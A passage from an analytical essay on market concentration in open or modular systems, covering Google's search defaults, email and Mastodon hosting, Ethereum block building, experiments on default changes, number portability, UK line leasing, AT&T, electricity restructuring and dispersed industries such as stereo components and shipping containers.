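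RFC 9518 is an argument from examples and represents Nottingham's own views, not a consensus among internet engineers. It doesn't estimate how often open standards fail to prevent concentrated control. But the history of search supports his argument, since Google became dominant without breaking or replacing any of the web's three original standards.

### Did users just choose better products?

Google maintains that it won "fair and square" by innovating and investing more than its competitors. It argues that rivals could have made Apple better offers and that anyone who disliked Google could change the setting. Mehta agreed in part, writing that Google was widely recognized as the best general search engine in the United States. Apple executive Eddy Cue testified that no price Microsoft could offer would have persuaded Apple to switch to Bing.

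The case that users chose the dominant product is even stronger for browsers. Windows came with Microsoft's browser, yet hundreds of millions of people downloaded Chrome. On Android phones, though, Chrome was usually preinstalled.

The court's findings give less support to the claim that entry stayed open. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), Mehta wrote that any genuine competition in search had not produced "fluid market shares, lost business, or new entrants." He found that Apple had estimated that running its own search engine would cost $6 billion a year on top of what it already spent. Neeva, a search company founded by a former head of Google's advertising business, closed its search engine in 2023 after about two years.

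Mehta also pointed out that Bing had 80 percent of searches on Microsoft's Edge browser, where it was the default. That figure probably exaggerates the power of defaults, because many people who prefer Google have left Edge for Chrome. Google's own forecast is more persuasive. In 2020 Google projected that it would lose 60 to 80 percent of its searches on iPhones and similar Apple devices if it were no longer the default in Safari. A forecast is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes people's defaults, but Google had a strong incentive to get it right.

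As in the Microsoft case, the court did not have to decide what would have happened without the illegal contracts. Google stresses that the court did not find that its customers would have chosen a rival. Google could therefore have led the market anyway, perhaps by a large margin. It first overtook older search engines because its search was better, and the contracts help explain why later rivals had little chance of overtaking it.

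Product quality is a weaker explanation for Google's dominance in advertising technology. Publishers complained about Google's auction rules for years, and Google tied its ad server to its ad exchange, AdX, which made rival ad servers less useful however good they were.

ChatGPT is the best recent evidence for open entry, because it gained hundreds of millions of users without being the default on their phones. Google cites the success of AI companies as a reason not to share its search data with them. But when OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, asked Google for access to its search results in 2024, Google refused. *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the technical committee told Mehta in November 2026 that Google could supply results to AI companies while preventing "grounding", the use of search results as source material for an AI's answers.

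## Measurements of systems designed to be decentralized

Email, the social network Mastodon and the digital ledger Ethereum were designed to let anyone run part of the system. Public records often show who runs each part, so outsiders can count how many parts each operator runs. Much of the evidence about Google and Microsoft, by contrast, came from company files that courts forced them to disclose.

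### Who handles the email

Anyone who owns a domain name can run a mail server or pay another company to run one. The owner lists the chosen server in a public entry called an MX record, which other servers look up to find where to deliver the domain's mail.

MX records can mislead about who runs a domain's email, as Liu, Akiwate and colleagues (2021) showed in *Who's Got Your Mail?* The MX record of gsipartners.com named a server under the company's own domain, but that server identified itself as Google's and used Google's security certificate. The researchers combined all three clues to identify email providers, and their method was right at least 97 percent of the time in samples they checked by hand.

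The study covered 93,538 domains that stayed among the million most popular from June 2017 to June 2021. Over that period, Google's share of these domains rose from 26.2 to 28.5 percent and Microsoft's from 7.9 to 10.8 percent. The share of domains that ran their own servers fell from 11.7 to 7.9 percent.

Artem Berezin, who measures email systems at the company Live Direct Marketing, gives a newer count in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*. The count covered about 659,000 popular domains on July 18, 2026. Google received mail for 21.8 percent of them and Microsoft for 16.8 percent, while the next named provider had 1.9 percent. The share of domains with their own servers had fallen from 44.6 percent in 2016 to 22.4 percent.

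The levels in the two studies aren't comparable, so Google's lower share here than in 2021 doesn't mean it lost customers. Berezin used a broader list of domains and relied on the names in MX records, so he would probably have counted gsipartners.com as running its own server. Both studies show mail moving to Google and Microsoft.

The choice of domains matters even more. DNS Archive's *State of Email DNS 2026* (2026) covers 30 million domains, popular or not, and finds that about three-quarters of mail hosting is outside Google and Microsoft. Many small businesses use the email that came with their website. Counts of domains, like counts of websites, give a florist with one mailbox the same weight as a bank with 50,000.

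Li, Lu and colleagues, in *Understanding and Characterizing Intermediate Paths of Email Delivery*, counted messages instead. Each server that handles an email adds a line to its header, and Coremail, a large Chinese provider, supplied the headers of 2.4 billion emails from 2024. After removing spam and incomplete records, the researchers had 105 million emails that had passed through servers between the sender's and the recipient's. Microsoft's outlook.com handled 66.4 percent of them. These intermediate servers scored 4,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, compared with 1,410 for cloud platforms. But Coremail handles little of the mail that Americans send each other, and the 66.4 percent excludes messages that traveled directly.

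The worldwide figure also doesn't show the large differences between countries. The index was 8,800 for senders in Peru and 1,600 for those in Kazakhstan, where a local company had 26 percent of the market. *On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web* (2024) similarly found that global counts of website hosting miss companies that are very important in one region.

A domain's MX record, which names the server that receives its mail, may not show that Google or Microsoft hosts the mailboxes. Zoom's record points to Proofpoint, a company that filters mail, but *They Will See Johnny's Message* (2026) infers from other public clues that Zoom's mailboxes are probably at Google.

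### Why spam filters favor large senders

Email's protocol lets any server offer a message to any other, but the receiving server can refuse it or put it in the spam folder, based partly on the reputation of the sender's IP address. *Why are intermediate sending platform IPs visible in email received headers*, a page by Suped, which sells email tools, reports expert advice that a good reputation is crucial for reaching the inbox.

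A small sender has trouble earning a good reputation with spam filters. Suppose a large provider sends 100 million messages in a month and recipients report 10,000 of them as spam, a rate of 0.01 percent. A family server sends 200 messages, and one recipient reports a message by mistake. Its rate is 0.5 percent, fifty times as high. The filter has little other evidence to use, because the family's server looks much like one that a spammer rented last week. The receiving company also has less reason to avoid blocking small senders by mistake. If it blocks Gmail, its customers will complain within minutes, but hardly any of them will notice if it blocks the family's server.

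One of Berezin's readers, who runs two mail servers for his family, wrote that Google usually marks his messages as spam and that Hotmail claims he is on a block list. Berezin replied that Microsoft has a form for getting off its list, which sometimes works and sometimes gets no reply or a canned one. These are anecdotes, and a fair test would be to send the same messages from large and small servers and compare how many arrive.

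The evidence is better that large mailbox companies can set terms for everyone else. In 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to publish a DMARC record, which tells receivers what to do with messages that fail an identity check. Berezin found a clear jump in the number of domains with such a record, to 458,467 by July 2026. Many domain owners did only what Google and Yahoo had required, which was to publish a record, and only 46.9 percent of the records fully enforced a policy.

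### Mastodon and Bluesky

Mastodon users join one of thousands of servers, each with its own operator, and can follow people on the others. *Challenges in the Decentralised Web* (Raman et al., 2019) traced these servers to the networks that hosted them. The servers were spread across 351 networks, but three networks hosted 62 percent of all users. Amazon's alone hosted more than 30 percent of users on 6 percent of the servers. The operators of those servers could set their own rules, but a failure at Amazon could take all of their servers offline at once.

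*An evidence-based and critical analysis of the Fediverse decentralization promises* (2024) counted active users in August 2024 on 21,146 servers in the Fediverse, the wider network that includes Mastodon. Half of the users were on the 20 largest servers, and 80 percent were on the 189 largest. Of all the servers, 82 percent had fewer than five active users.

The 2019 study counted hosting networks and the 2024 study counted servers, so comparing them can't show whether Mastodon became more concentrated. If the 20 largest servers all rented machines from one company, the 2024 count would not reveal it. But a network with half of its users on 20 servers is still dispersed compared with search engines or phones, and the 2024 study found that visits to social networks in general were more concentrated.

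That result depends on leaving out Threads, Meta's social network. Threads had 150 million active users in April 2024, while mastodon.social, the best-known Mastodon server, had about 225,000 that August. Fediverse users could follow Threads accounts, but Threads users could not follow people on other servers. If Threads had been counted as a server, Meta would have had well over 90 percent of the users.

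Bluesky, a newer network, divides its work among servers that store users' data, servers that collect and pass on everyone's posts, and apps that display them. Anyone may run any of these parts. According to *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024), the Bluesky company ran the default data servers, though users had recently become able to run their own.

The other parts of Bluesky usually consult a shared directory to find a user's data. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) downloaded the whole directory and found 66.9 million identities. This figure counts registrations, so it doesn't measure how many people still use Bluesky or how many have left the company's servers. The directory is a possible bottleneck because a data server is of little use if nobody can look up its location. Someone else could copy the directory, since its contents are public, but the copy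 would work only if the apps used it.

### Ethereum's separation of builders from validators

Ethereum is a public ledger for payments and automated contracts. Its validators, who put up money as a guarantee of honest behavior, take turns adding a block of transactions every 12 seconds.

Whoever arranges the transactions in a block can make a lot of money from their order. If someone is about to buy a large amount of a digital token, which will raise its price, the arranger can buy the token just before that purchase and sell it just after. Finding such opportunities takes fast computers and skilled traders, so large validators would have earned more on each dollar they put up than small ones, and might eventually have displaced them.

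Ethereum's developers responded by separating the job of choosing a block from the job of building it. Specialist builders collect transactions, arrange them into blocks and bid to have their blocks chosen. The validator whose turn it is takes the highest bid. Intermediaries called relays check the blocks and hide their contents until the validator has committed to one. This system produced more than 92.5 percent of blocks in December 2025, according to *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

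Separating block building from validation on Ethereum seems to have helped small validators, who can now accept the same bids as large ones without any trading skill. But block building became highly concentrated. In late 2022 no builder built more than 20 percent of blocks. By September 2024 Titan and Beaverbuild together built 87.7 percent.

Rated's *PBS Landscape*, an undated snapshot of about a day's blocks, attributes 50.6 percent of them to Titan, 29.9 percent to BuilderNet and 15.5 percent to Quasar. Those three made 96 percent of the blocks, though sixteen builders were active. BuilderNet is a joint project in which Flashbots, Beaverbuild and Nethermind run separate builders that share transactions. Counting it as one builder makes sense if those builders don't bid against each other, but no single company controls all of it.

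### Private transactions and fast bids

Traders can send their transactions to a public waiting list or privately to a builder they choose. Sending them privately keeps a trading strategy secret and may earn a refund of part of the fee.

Suppose two builders both have public transactions worth $100, and one also has private transactions worth $40. The builder without private transactions can't bid more than $100 without losing money, so the other can win with a bid of $101 and keep $39. Traders want their transactions in the next block, so they prefer to send them to a builder that wins often, which helps that builder win more. A newcomer has trouble attracting traders because it needs their transactions to win blocks.

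Zhang and colleagues examined all Ethereum transactions from September 2023 to August 2025 and grouped them into 164,249 streams by the contract they used. Seventy-five of these streams, which went largely to particular builders, supplied 71 percent of builders' trading revenue.

A builder's share of blocks can understate its advantage. Rosenmayr and Samadi (2026), in *The State of Ethereum Block Building since 2024, Part II*, estimated that Titan made about half of the blocks but kept 80 to 85 percent of the money left over after builders had paid validators. Four of the seven largest fee payers seemed to send their transactions only to Titan. The estimate doesn't subtract refunds that Titan may pay traders later, so Titan's profit is probably smaller. Rosenmayr and Samadi's firm, Greenfield, has invested in Titan's parent company.

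*The Centralizing Effects of Private Order Flow on Proposer-Builder Separation* (Gupta, Pai and Resnick, 2023) predicted that private transactions would favor builders that also traded for themselves. The prediction came when several builders were still winning regularly, which makes it more impressive than an explanation after the fact. It fits the rise of Beaverbuild and of rsync, a builder owned by the trading firm Wintermute, but fits later events less well. Rsync stopped operating in December 2025, Wintermute now seems to use Titan, and much of Titan's advantage comes from other firms' trades.

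Researchers also disagree about how secure the leaders are. Zhang and colleagues found that after October 2024 the leaders' daily share of blocks no longer correlated closely with their revenue from exclusive streams, and concluded that the leaders had become entrenched and that the separation itself makes concentration inevitable. Correlations in a single system are limited evidence for such strong conclusions. When Beaverbuild gave up its own builder for BuilderNet in 2025, some of its best customers moved to Titan, which suggests that a leader still depends on keeping its traders.

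A company can enter the block-building market if it can afford losses. Quasar and BuilderNet both won blocks by paying validators more than the blocks were worth. Around September 2025, builders lost money on 70 to 82 percent of all blocks.

Speed is the other common explanation for the concentration. In *The Block Auction Infrastructure Race*, Data Always analyzed bids at Ultrasound, the largest relay. In early 2023 a leading bid typically lasted 84 milliseconds before someone beat it, and by late 2024 it lasted 20. The leading builders had moved their machines next to the relays. The typical margin by which they outbid each other also fell, from 0.47 percent to 0.09 percent. When bids are that close, a builder that reacts 20 milliseconds late may lose a block it could have afforded, and the runner-up earns nothing. The analysis shows that the race is expensive, but it doesn't measure how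 many extra blocks a faster connection wins. Data Always works for Flashbots, which competes with Titan.

### Who can leave, and who can be shut out

A company may serve most users without being able to keep them from leaving. These systems differ considerably in what users can take with them when they leave.

| User | What the user can keep | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Company with its own domain, hosted by Google | Its addresses and contacts | If it runs its own server, filters may reject its mail |
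| Person with a gmail.com address | Contacts and copies of old messages | The address stays with Google |
| Mastodon user | Followers | Old posts stay behind, and the old server has to cooperate |
| Bluesky user | Identity, followers and posts | Other people's apps must be able to find the new data server |
| Ethereum user | Funds and account | Someone must include each transaction in a block |

A company that uses Google for email at its own domain can leave by changing its MX record, and its correspondents won't notice. A person with a Gmail address is in roughly the position of an American telephone customer before the Telecommunications Act of 1996, who could lose their number by changing companies. Counts of MX records include gmail.com as only one domain, so they omit almost all the people who would find it hardest to leave.

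Bluesky offers its users the most protection in theory. *The Astrosky Ecosystem* (2026), which describes a platform for astronomers built on Bluesky's protocol, argues that if the company turned hostile, users could move their data and continue using a copy of the app. That is technically plausible, but someone would have to pay for the copy, and enough people would have to choose the same one.

A company can also keep the power to exclude users who can easily leave its service. An email user can move from Google to another provider and still need Google's filter to accept messages to Gmail users. Ethereum's builders can't take a user's funds, but they can leave a transaction out of their blocks. If the three builders that produce 96 percent of blocks all refused a transaction, it would wait about 25 blocks on average, or five minutes instead of 12 seconds. That delay would matter little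 to someone paying rent, but it could eliminate a trader's profit. Researchers can estimate the possible delay from each builder's share of blocks, but to find out whether builders actually cause delays, they would have to look for transactions that waited while others offering lower fees went through.

Ethereum's developers are working on both parts of this problem. An upgrade called Glamsterdam, due on a public test network on December 15, 2026, would write the separation of builders and validators into Ethereum's rules. That would reduce the need for relays, but builders would still compete for private transactions. The next upgrade is supposed to make it harder for builders to exclude valid transactions, but in November developers debated dropping that feature to focus on protection against quantum computers, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi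 testnet on Dec. 15* (2026). They had not yet set a date for Glamsterdam on the main network.

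## Experiments and policy changes: what happened when access or defaults were altered

Google pays Apple to be the default search engine on iPhones, but many iPhone owners might use Google anyway. Histories rarely show how much a default affects what people use, because too many things change at once. Researchers can better identify a cause when something changes for one group but not for a similar one.

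In an experiment, researchers decide at random who gets the change, but to study a change in the law, they have to find a comparison group. Suppose Google's share falls by 3 points in a country with a new rule and by 1 point in similar countries without it. The estimated effect of the rule is then a fall of 2 points, provided Google's share would otherwise have changed by the same amount in all these countries.

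### Paying people to try Bing

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, ran the most informative experiment on defaults. In spring 2024 they recruited American desktop users from an online survey panel, who installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The 1,461 people who kept it for two months make up the sample, and 96 percent of them had been using Google. The researchers divided the Google users at random into four groups:

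- The control group learned how to change their browser bookmarks, which should have no effect on search.
- The active-choice group had to say which search engine they wanted as their default, then followed instructions for setting it.
- The switch-bonus group could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks, after which they had to make the same active choice.
- The default-change group could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days. Nobody reminded them to change it back.

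| Group | Bing's share of searches during the paid period | Bing's share near the end |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No payment | 1% |
| Active choice | No payment | 2.5% |
| Switch bonus | 60% | 22% |
| Default change | 73% | About 40% |

The active-choice result supports Google's view that people use it because they prefer it. With the settings page open, only 1.2 percent of Google users chose Bing, while 14 percent of Bing users chose Google.

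The switch-bonus result greatly weakens that support. About a third of the people who took $10 to use Bing for two weeks kept it when they had to choose again without further payment. When later asked why, 66 percent of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected. Many Google users apparently preferred Google partly because they had never used anything else for that long. A default can therefore protect the leading product even if changing it takes ten seconds, because people who never try an alternative don't find out whether they would prefer it.

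The default-change group shows a second effect, inattention. Among those still using Bing at the end, 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, while 38 percent said they preferred Bing. The difference between 40 and 22 percent in the table somewhat overstates this effect, because more people will agree to use Bing for two days than for two weeks. Among only those who accepted the offers, Bing's final share was 46 percent in the default-change group and 35 percent in the switch-bonus group.

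The payments also showed how much people cared which search engine they used. Paying them $1 gave Bing 31 percent of searches for two weeks, but paying them $25 still left Google with about a quarter.

For some participants, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results on each page. They rated Bing lower, but its share fell by only about 3.4 points, an estimate too imprecise to rule out either no change or a fall of 9 points. In Sutton's theory, heavy spending on quality keeps a market concentrated only if customers respond to quality. A response this weak would suggest that better results are not the main reason users stay with Google, although two weeks may be too short for worse results to damage a search engine's reputation.

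### What the search model predicts

Allcott and colleagues then fitted a model to these results and used it to simulate several policies for the American desktop market, where the model gives Bing 11 percent:

- A choice screen in Chrome would add 1.3 points to Bing's share.
- Making Bing the default in every browser would add 39 points. But it would leave the average user worse off by the equivalent of $73 a year, because many people who strongly prefer Google would never switch back.
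- Making Bing the default at first and showing a choice screen later would take 15 points from Google and leave users about as well off as before.
- Giving Bing Google's data on queries and clicks would hardly change anything. For queries Bing had not seen before, the share of searches that led to a click would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 percent.

If the last estimate is right, the data sharing ordered in the American search case may help competitors less than either side expects. But the estimate relies on stronger assumptions than the rest of the study and covers only part of what the court ordered Google to share.

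The experiment's groups were fairly small, with 149 people in active choice and 136 in default change. The participants took surveys for money, and such people may be unusually willing to change search engines for $10. The experiment also covered only desktop computers, and changing a default may be harder on a phone. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research and a fourth had consulted for Google in litigation, so any bias from these past ties would not all favor the same company.

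### Choice screens on Android phones

*Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2025) compares three regulatory changes to how the default search engine is set on Android devices. Russia had Google offer all Android users a choice of Google, Yandex or Mail.ru. In the European Economic Area (EEA), Google showed a choice screen only when someone set up a new Android device, and the list of search engines changed regularly. Turkey made Google change its contracts so that phone makers could negotiate over the default, but did not use a choice screen.

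The researchers compared search engines' market shares in these places with those in countries that had made no such change. They estimate that the changes reduced Google's share of mobile searches by less than 1 percentage point in the EEA, but by more than 10 points in both Russia and Turkey.

Part of the difference arises because only people who get new phones see the screen. If people replace a quarter of their phones each year, and 4 percent of those who see the screen choose another search engine, Google loses 1 percentage point of market share in the first year. In a 2023 draft, Decarolis and colleagues estimated that showing the European screen on every Android device would have reduced Google's share by about 3 points. They estimated that guaranteeing the strongest local rival a place on the screen would also have reduced it by about 3 points.

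That is still far less than Google lost in Russia, where Yandex was a familiar search engine of similar quality. Yandex was also willing to invest in Turkey, where phone makers could now sell it the default position. Few Europeans had a rival like this to choose. This fits the American experiment, in which people rarely picked a search engine they hadn't used.

Three cases can't separate the effect of Yandex from the effect of the rules, because both varied together. The estimates also depend on the method. The 2023 draft put Google's loss at about 7 points in Russia and under 2 in the EEA.

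Changing defaults may affect which browser people use more than which search engine they use. Takshashila Institution's *Browser Choice vs Defaults* (2026) describes a study of the choice screens required by the EU's Digital Markets Act, in which many mobile users did not stay with the preinstalled browser. This is a second-hand account, and what people pick on a screen can differ from what they use a year later. People might be more willing to choose an unfamiliar browser than an unfamiliar search engine because most browsers show them the same pages.

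### Keeping the telephone number

Telephone customers who changed companies used to lose their number. Number portability, which lets them keep it, removes a large obstacle to switching. One might expect this to lower prices, though in theory it could also raise them. Suppose a carrier charges everyone $100 a month and has 1,000 captive customers. A $10 price cut loses it $10,000 a month from them and brings in $90 a month from each new customer. The carrier loses money if the cut attracts 100 new customers and gains if it attracts 200. In a fast-growing market, carriers may charge less because the customers they win will be captive later, and portability removes that reason to keep prices low.

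Viard (2007), in *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?*, tested this question on American toll-free numbers. Until May 1993, the three digits after "800" identified the long-distance company, so a mail-order firm that left AT&T had to change its number and reprint its catalogs. Regulators barred carriers from charging new and existing customers different prices for the same service. The market was also growing quickly, which made it less certain that prices would fall once customers could keep their numbers when they switched carriers.

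Viard examined 219 AT&T contracts with large businesses from 1990 to 1994, using those without toll-free service as a control group. He estimates that number portability lowered toll-free prices by about 14 percent for the average customer, while prices in the control group did not change significantly. Prices fell more for larger contracts, whose customers probably had the most to lose from a new number. Part of the fall came in contracts signed after regulators had announced portability but before it took effect.

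Regulators also let many customers cancel their AT&T contracts when portability began, which could have lowered prices too. Viard offers evidence that this did not cause the fall in prices, but the two changes came so close together that some doubt remains. He had no comprehensive records of who switched, so the study gives better evidence on prices than on market shares.

Mobile customers in the United States got the same right in November 2003. *Reducing Switching Costs to Promote Competition* (Chen, Syed Shah and Zhu, 2025) found that average list prices fell by 5.4 percent, or about $130 over a two-year contract. Companies with larger market shares cut their prices more.

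Customers also moved between companies. Verizon, which had the best service quality in the data, and AT&T, which had the worst, both cut list prices by just under 6 percent. Verizon gained 1.3 percentage points of market share in the average city, while AT&T lost 4.2. Some AT&T customers had apparently been putting up with a poor network to keep their phone numbers. The portability rule helped a company that was already large, so making it easier for customers to leave does not necessarily spread them among more suppliers.

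The estimate for mobile prices is less reliable than Viard's because all the major markets changed at once, which left no comparison group, and the data end in June 2004. If mobile prices were already falling for other reasons, the 5.4 percent includes some of that decline.

### Leasing BT's lines

Number portability does little to help an entrant that has no line to the customer's house. The UK, like the rest of the European Union at the time, required its former telephone monopoly to lease its local lines to competitors, an arrangement called local-loop unbundling. Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven studied its effects on broadband in *Unbundling the Incumbent* (2015).

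A British entrant could resell a connection that BT managed, or it could lease the line and put its own equipment in BT's exchange. The second option cost roughly £100,000 per exchange but gave the entrant control over the service. Nardotto and colleagues had quarterly data on all 5,587 exchanges from late 2005 to late 2009. By the end of 2009, entrants had put equipment in 36 percent of the exchanges. These were mostly the large ones, so about 85 percent of lines had at least one entrant available.

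| Share of UK broadband customers | End of 2005 | End of 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| BT | 26% | 25% |
| Rivals reselling BT's connections | 41% | 15% |
| Rivals with their own equipment on BT's lines | 2% | 38% |
| Cable | 31% | 22% |

Leasing brought in entrants and gave households more companies to choose from, but BT's own share barely changed. The entrants grew mainly by replacing resale, and cable's share also fell. The share of customers whose broadband ran over BT's local network (the sum of the first three rows) rose from 69 to 78 percent.

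Entry depended heavily on the size of the exchange. In 2005 an exchange needed about 29,000 lines to attract one entrant and 111,000 to attract three, or 3.8 times as many. This is close to the ratio given by the simple entry formula in Sutton's theory, in which going from two firms (BT and one entrant) to four takes a market four times as large. By the end of 2009 the thresholds had fallen to about 11,000 and 29,000 lines.

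Entrants increased broadband adoption only at first. In the early years, exchanges that gained an entrant saw the share of lines with broadband rise by about 2.5 percentage points more over time than exchanges that did not. The effect then shrank, and by 2009 it was negative. By then nearly two-thirds of lines had broadband with or without entrants, so leasing seems to have sped up adoption without raising its eventual level. Competition from cable, which had its own wires, added about 2 points on average, and that effect was more stable.

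The effect on quality was still there in 2009, when about a million speed tests showed faster connections at exchanges with entrants. The whole difference came from the entrants' customers. BT's own customers at those exchanges did not get significantly faster service, so there is no sign that access to the lines pushed BT to improve its speeds.

The study has no data on prices, so it can't show whether customers were better off overall. All the speed tests come from one year, which makes it harder to rule out that entrants chose places where connections would have been fast anyway. BT had created a separate division in 2005 to run its local network and serve its rivals on equal terms, so the results describe leasing combined with partial separation. Leasing from a less cooperative owner might have worked less well.

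### Free patents in 1956, a breakup in 1984

The 1956 antitrust settlement with AT&T gave competitors access to the company's technology but not to its customers. AT&T had to license 7,820 patents without royalties, but it kept its equipment maker, Western Electric, and the local telephone companies that bought nearly everything Western Electric made.

In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) measured how often other companies' new patents cited Bell's, a rough sign of how much those companies built on Bell's inventions. They used similar patents that Bell did not own as a control group. In the 2017 version of the study, they estimated that citations of Bell's patents rose by 17 percent, or about 1,000, in the first five years. The increase was 32 percent among start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6 percent among large, established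 companies, which had probably found it easier to negotiate licenses before.

The researchers found the increase only outside telecommunications, where about 58 percent of Bell's patents had their main use, and not in telecommunications equipment, the industry the lawsuit was about. A company could now use Bell's designs to make a better telephone, but Bell's local companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect equipment made by anyone else.

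Citations are an imperfect measure, since an inventor can use an idea without citing it. The settlement also barred Bell from entering other industries, so a young semiconductor company got both free use of Bell's patents and protection from competition with Bell. Some of the gain may have come from that protection.

The patent licenses had left one problem in place, which was that the firm that made the equipment also owned the local telephone companies. The 1984 breakup of the Bell System separated them. In *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer found that telecommunications patenting by American inventors increased after the breakup, mainly at companies unrelated to Bell.

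Together the two studies suggest that free technology is of little use in a layer where the only large buyer is also the main competitor. The comparison is imperfect, though, because by 1984 regulators had already opened the market for home telephones, and digital electronics had given inventors much more to patent.

### Cheaper power plants, dearer electricity

American electricity gives a reason to doubt that separating a bottleneck from the businesses around it also lowers prices, as the AT&T case might suggest. In the late 1990s some states separated power plants from the utilities that delivered the electricity and let wholesale markets set the price of power. Other states kept the older system, in which one regulated company generated and delivered the power.

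In *Deregulation, Market Power, and Prices*, Alexander MacKay and Ignacia Mercadal compared utilities in states that restructured their electricity markets with utilities in states that kept regulation. They found that generating costs fell modestly after restructuring but markups rose by more, so customers paid higher prices than they would have under regulation.

Suppose a plant produces electricity for 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, and a regulator lets the utility charge 4.5 cents. After the separation, the plant's new owner cuts the cost to 3.8 cents. But only a few companies can supply the area on a hot afternoon, and the wholesale price averages 5 cents. Customers pay half a cent more per kilowatt-hour even though the plant has become more efficient.

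Differences in price regulation partly reconcile the earlier evidence on electricity. Pérez-González found that some utilities lowered their prices after the 1935 act separated them from their holding companies, but state regulators still controlled those prices. Restructuring in the 1990s also separated ownership, but it removed price regulation from generation at the same time, and the new competition was sometimes too weak to replace that regulation.

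Many of the states that restructured already had high prices, and some relied heavily on natural gas, whose cost rose sharply in the 2000s. A comparison with other states has to account for both, and economists still disagree about how much of the later difference in prices came from restructuring.

### Which changes moved what

| Change | Clearest effect | What moved little, or the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
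| Choice screens for search | Under 1 point from Google in the EEA, over 10 in Russia | Choices of unfamiliar search engines |
| A new default | Large shift to Bing | About half the shift disappeared within two months |
| Portable numbers | Prices down by about 5 to 14 percent | A large mobile carrier gained customers |
| Leased telephone lines | Many entrants, with faster service | BT's share and its own customers' speeds |
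| Free patents | More innovation outside telecommunications | Innovation in telephone equipment |
| Breakup of AT&T | More innovation in telecommunications | Local monopolies remained |
| Electricity restructuring | Somewhat cheaper generation | Customers' prices rose |

Market shares moved most when the default changed or when people already knew a rival. But market shares are a poor test of portability, because when customers can leave more easily, a company may cut its prices to keep them. Market shares may then stay the same even though customers pay less.

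None of these changes gave customers a second local telephone network or a second search engine as large as Google. The access rules and the breakup changed how the owner of a bottleneck could treat other companies. The benefits depended on the rules staying in force, as American entrants found when their cheapest leases ended.

Most of the studies also follow a single market for no more than a few years, and control can take longer to shift. A careful study of American telephones that ended in 1907 would have shown thriving competition but not the independents' later decline.

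## Modular industries that stayed dispersed, and what set them apart

Electricity, cloud computing and web search all consolidated, and all required building something expensive, such as a power plant or a search index. These cases alone don't establish that expensive parts lead to concentrated control, because technologies that stayed dispersed may have needed expensive parts too.

Suppose there have been 40 modular industries, of which 10 consolidated and 30 did not. Nine of the 10 needed an expensive part. If 27 of the other 30 also needed one, then 9 of the 36 industries with an expensive part consolidated, as did 1 of the 4 without one. Both rates are 25 percent, so the expensive part made no difference. Someone who studied only the 10 that consolidated would find an expensive part in nine of them and might well think it was the cause.

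The five cases were chosen because they consolidated, so they can't show how often modular industries do. The true rate could be 5 in 6 or 5 in 500. Comparing them with modular industries that stayed dispersed can at least rule out some explanations for consolidation.

### Stereo components

*Networks and innovation in a modular system* (Langlois and Robertson, 1992) compares stereo equipment with personal computers. After the Second World War, some American enthusiasts wanted better sound than the large phonograph makers offered. The makers saw little reason to supply it, since listeners in one survey had preferred broadcasts without the highest frequencies by more than two to one. Some of the enthusiasts, including former servicemen trained in electronics, started their own companies.

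Most of these companies made only a few components, such as amplifiers or speakers, because they lacked the money and skill to make a whole system. Their products therefore had to work with those of other firms. Customers tried out combinations in specialist shops, which could demonstrate only components that connected to one another.

RCA, which made both records and players, tried to establish a closed system after its rival Columbia introduced the long-playing record (LP) in 1948. Ninety percent of classical pieces could each fit on one LP. Columbia made no players, so it gave the manufacturer Philco much of the technology for one. It offered to license the LP process to competing record companies, although no basic patents covered it. RCA responded with a smaller record that had a large center hole, and with players whose spindles were too thick for an LP. But a cheap plastic or metal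 insert let people play RCA's records on other companies' machines. RCA lost $4.5 million on records before it started issuing LPs in January 1950, while Columbia made $3 million over the same period.

Langlois and Robertson give no market shares, and ownership of the well-known brands has since become more concentrated. Harman, a Samsung company that already owned JBL and Mark Levinson, bought Denon, Marantz and Bowers & Wilkins in 2025. But a Denon amplifier still works with almost anyone's speakers, so Harman can't charge other speaker makers for access to it. Many people have also stopped buying separate components, though no firm closed the interface between them. By the early 1990s, packaged systems from Pioneer and Sony were already good enough for most listeners, and wireless speakers now put everything in one box.

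Langlois and Robertson thought the personal computer had developed in much the same way as the stereo. In both industries, hobbyists improved the weak components, and companies that insisted on making everything did badly. Digital Equipment Corporation, then the second-largest computer maker, designed nearly every part of its main personal computer and lost about $900 million on desktop machines. Langlois and Robertson correctly saw that IBM did not control the PC, but they did not identify Microsoft as the company gaining control of it. Nearly every IBM-compatible computer ran an operating system that Microsoft owned, whereas anyone could press an LP or build a player for one. Langlois and Robertson knew both industries well, but in 1992 they did not treat this difference as decisive.

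### Shipping containers

In the late 1950s, American shipping lines designed their own containers. Sea-Land's were 35 feet long and Matson's were 24, and equipment built for one could not easily handle the other. In the 1960s, standards committees agreed on a few lengths, including 20 and 40 feet, and on a steel corner fitting that lets any crane lift the box and any ship lock it in place. Sea-Land gave up royalties on its patents for the fitting.

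The container standard is still open, but shipping lines have merged. The 20 largest had about half of the world's container shipping capacity in 1996 and about nine-tenths in 2022, when the four largest had more than half. Many of the large lines also share space on one another's ships. Three Chinese companies make more than 80 percent of the containers.

Still, an exporter can send a container with Maersk this month and an identical one with MSC next month, and the same trucks and cranes will handle both. The lines' power over prices also seems to depend heavily on how scarce ships are. The average spot price for moving a 40-foot container on the main routes was about $1,400 before the pandemic. It passed $10,000 in September 2021, when ports were congested and demand was high, and fell back to about its pre-pandemic level two years later. Four firms with secure control of a bottleneck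 would probably have kept more of that increase.

Shipping containers are therefore only partly a dispersed case. Nobody controls the interface, but a few lines own most of the ships.

### Linux

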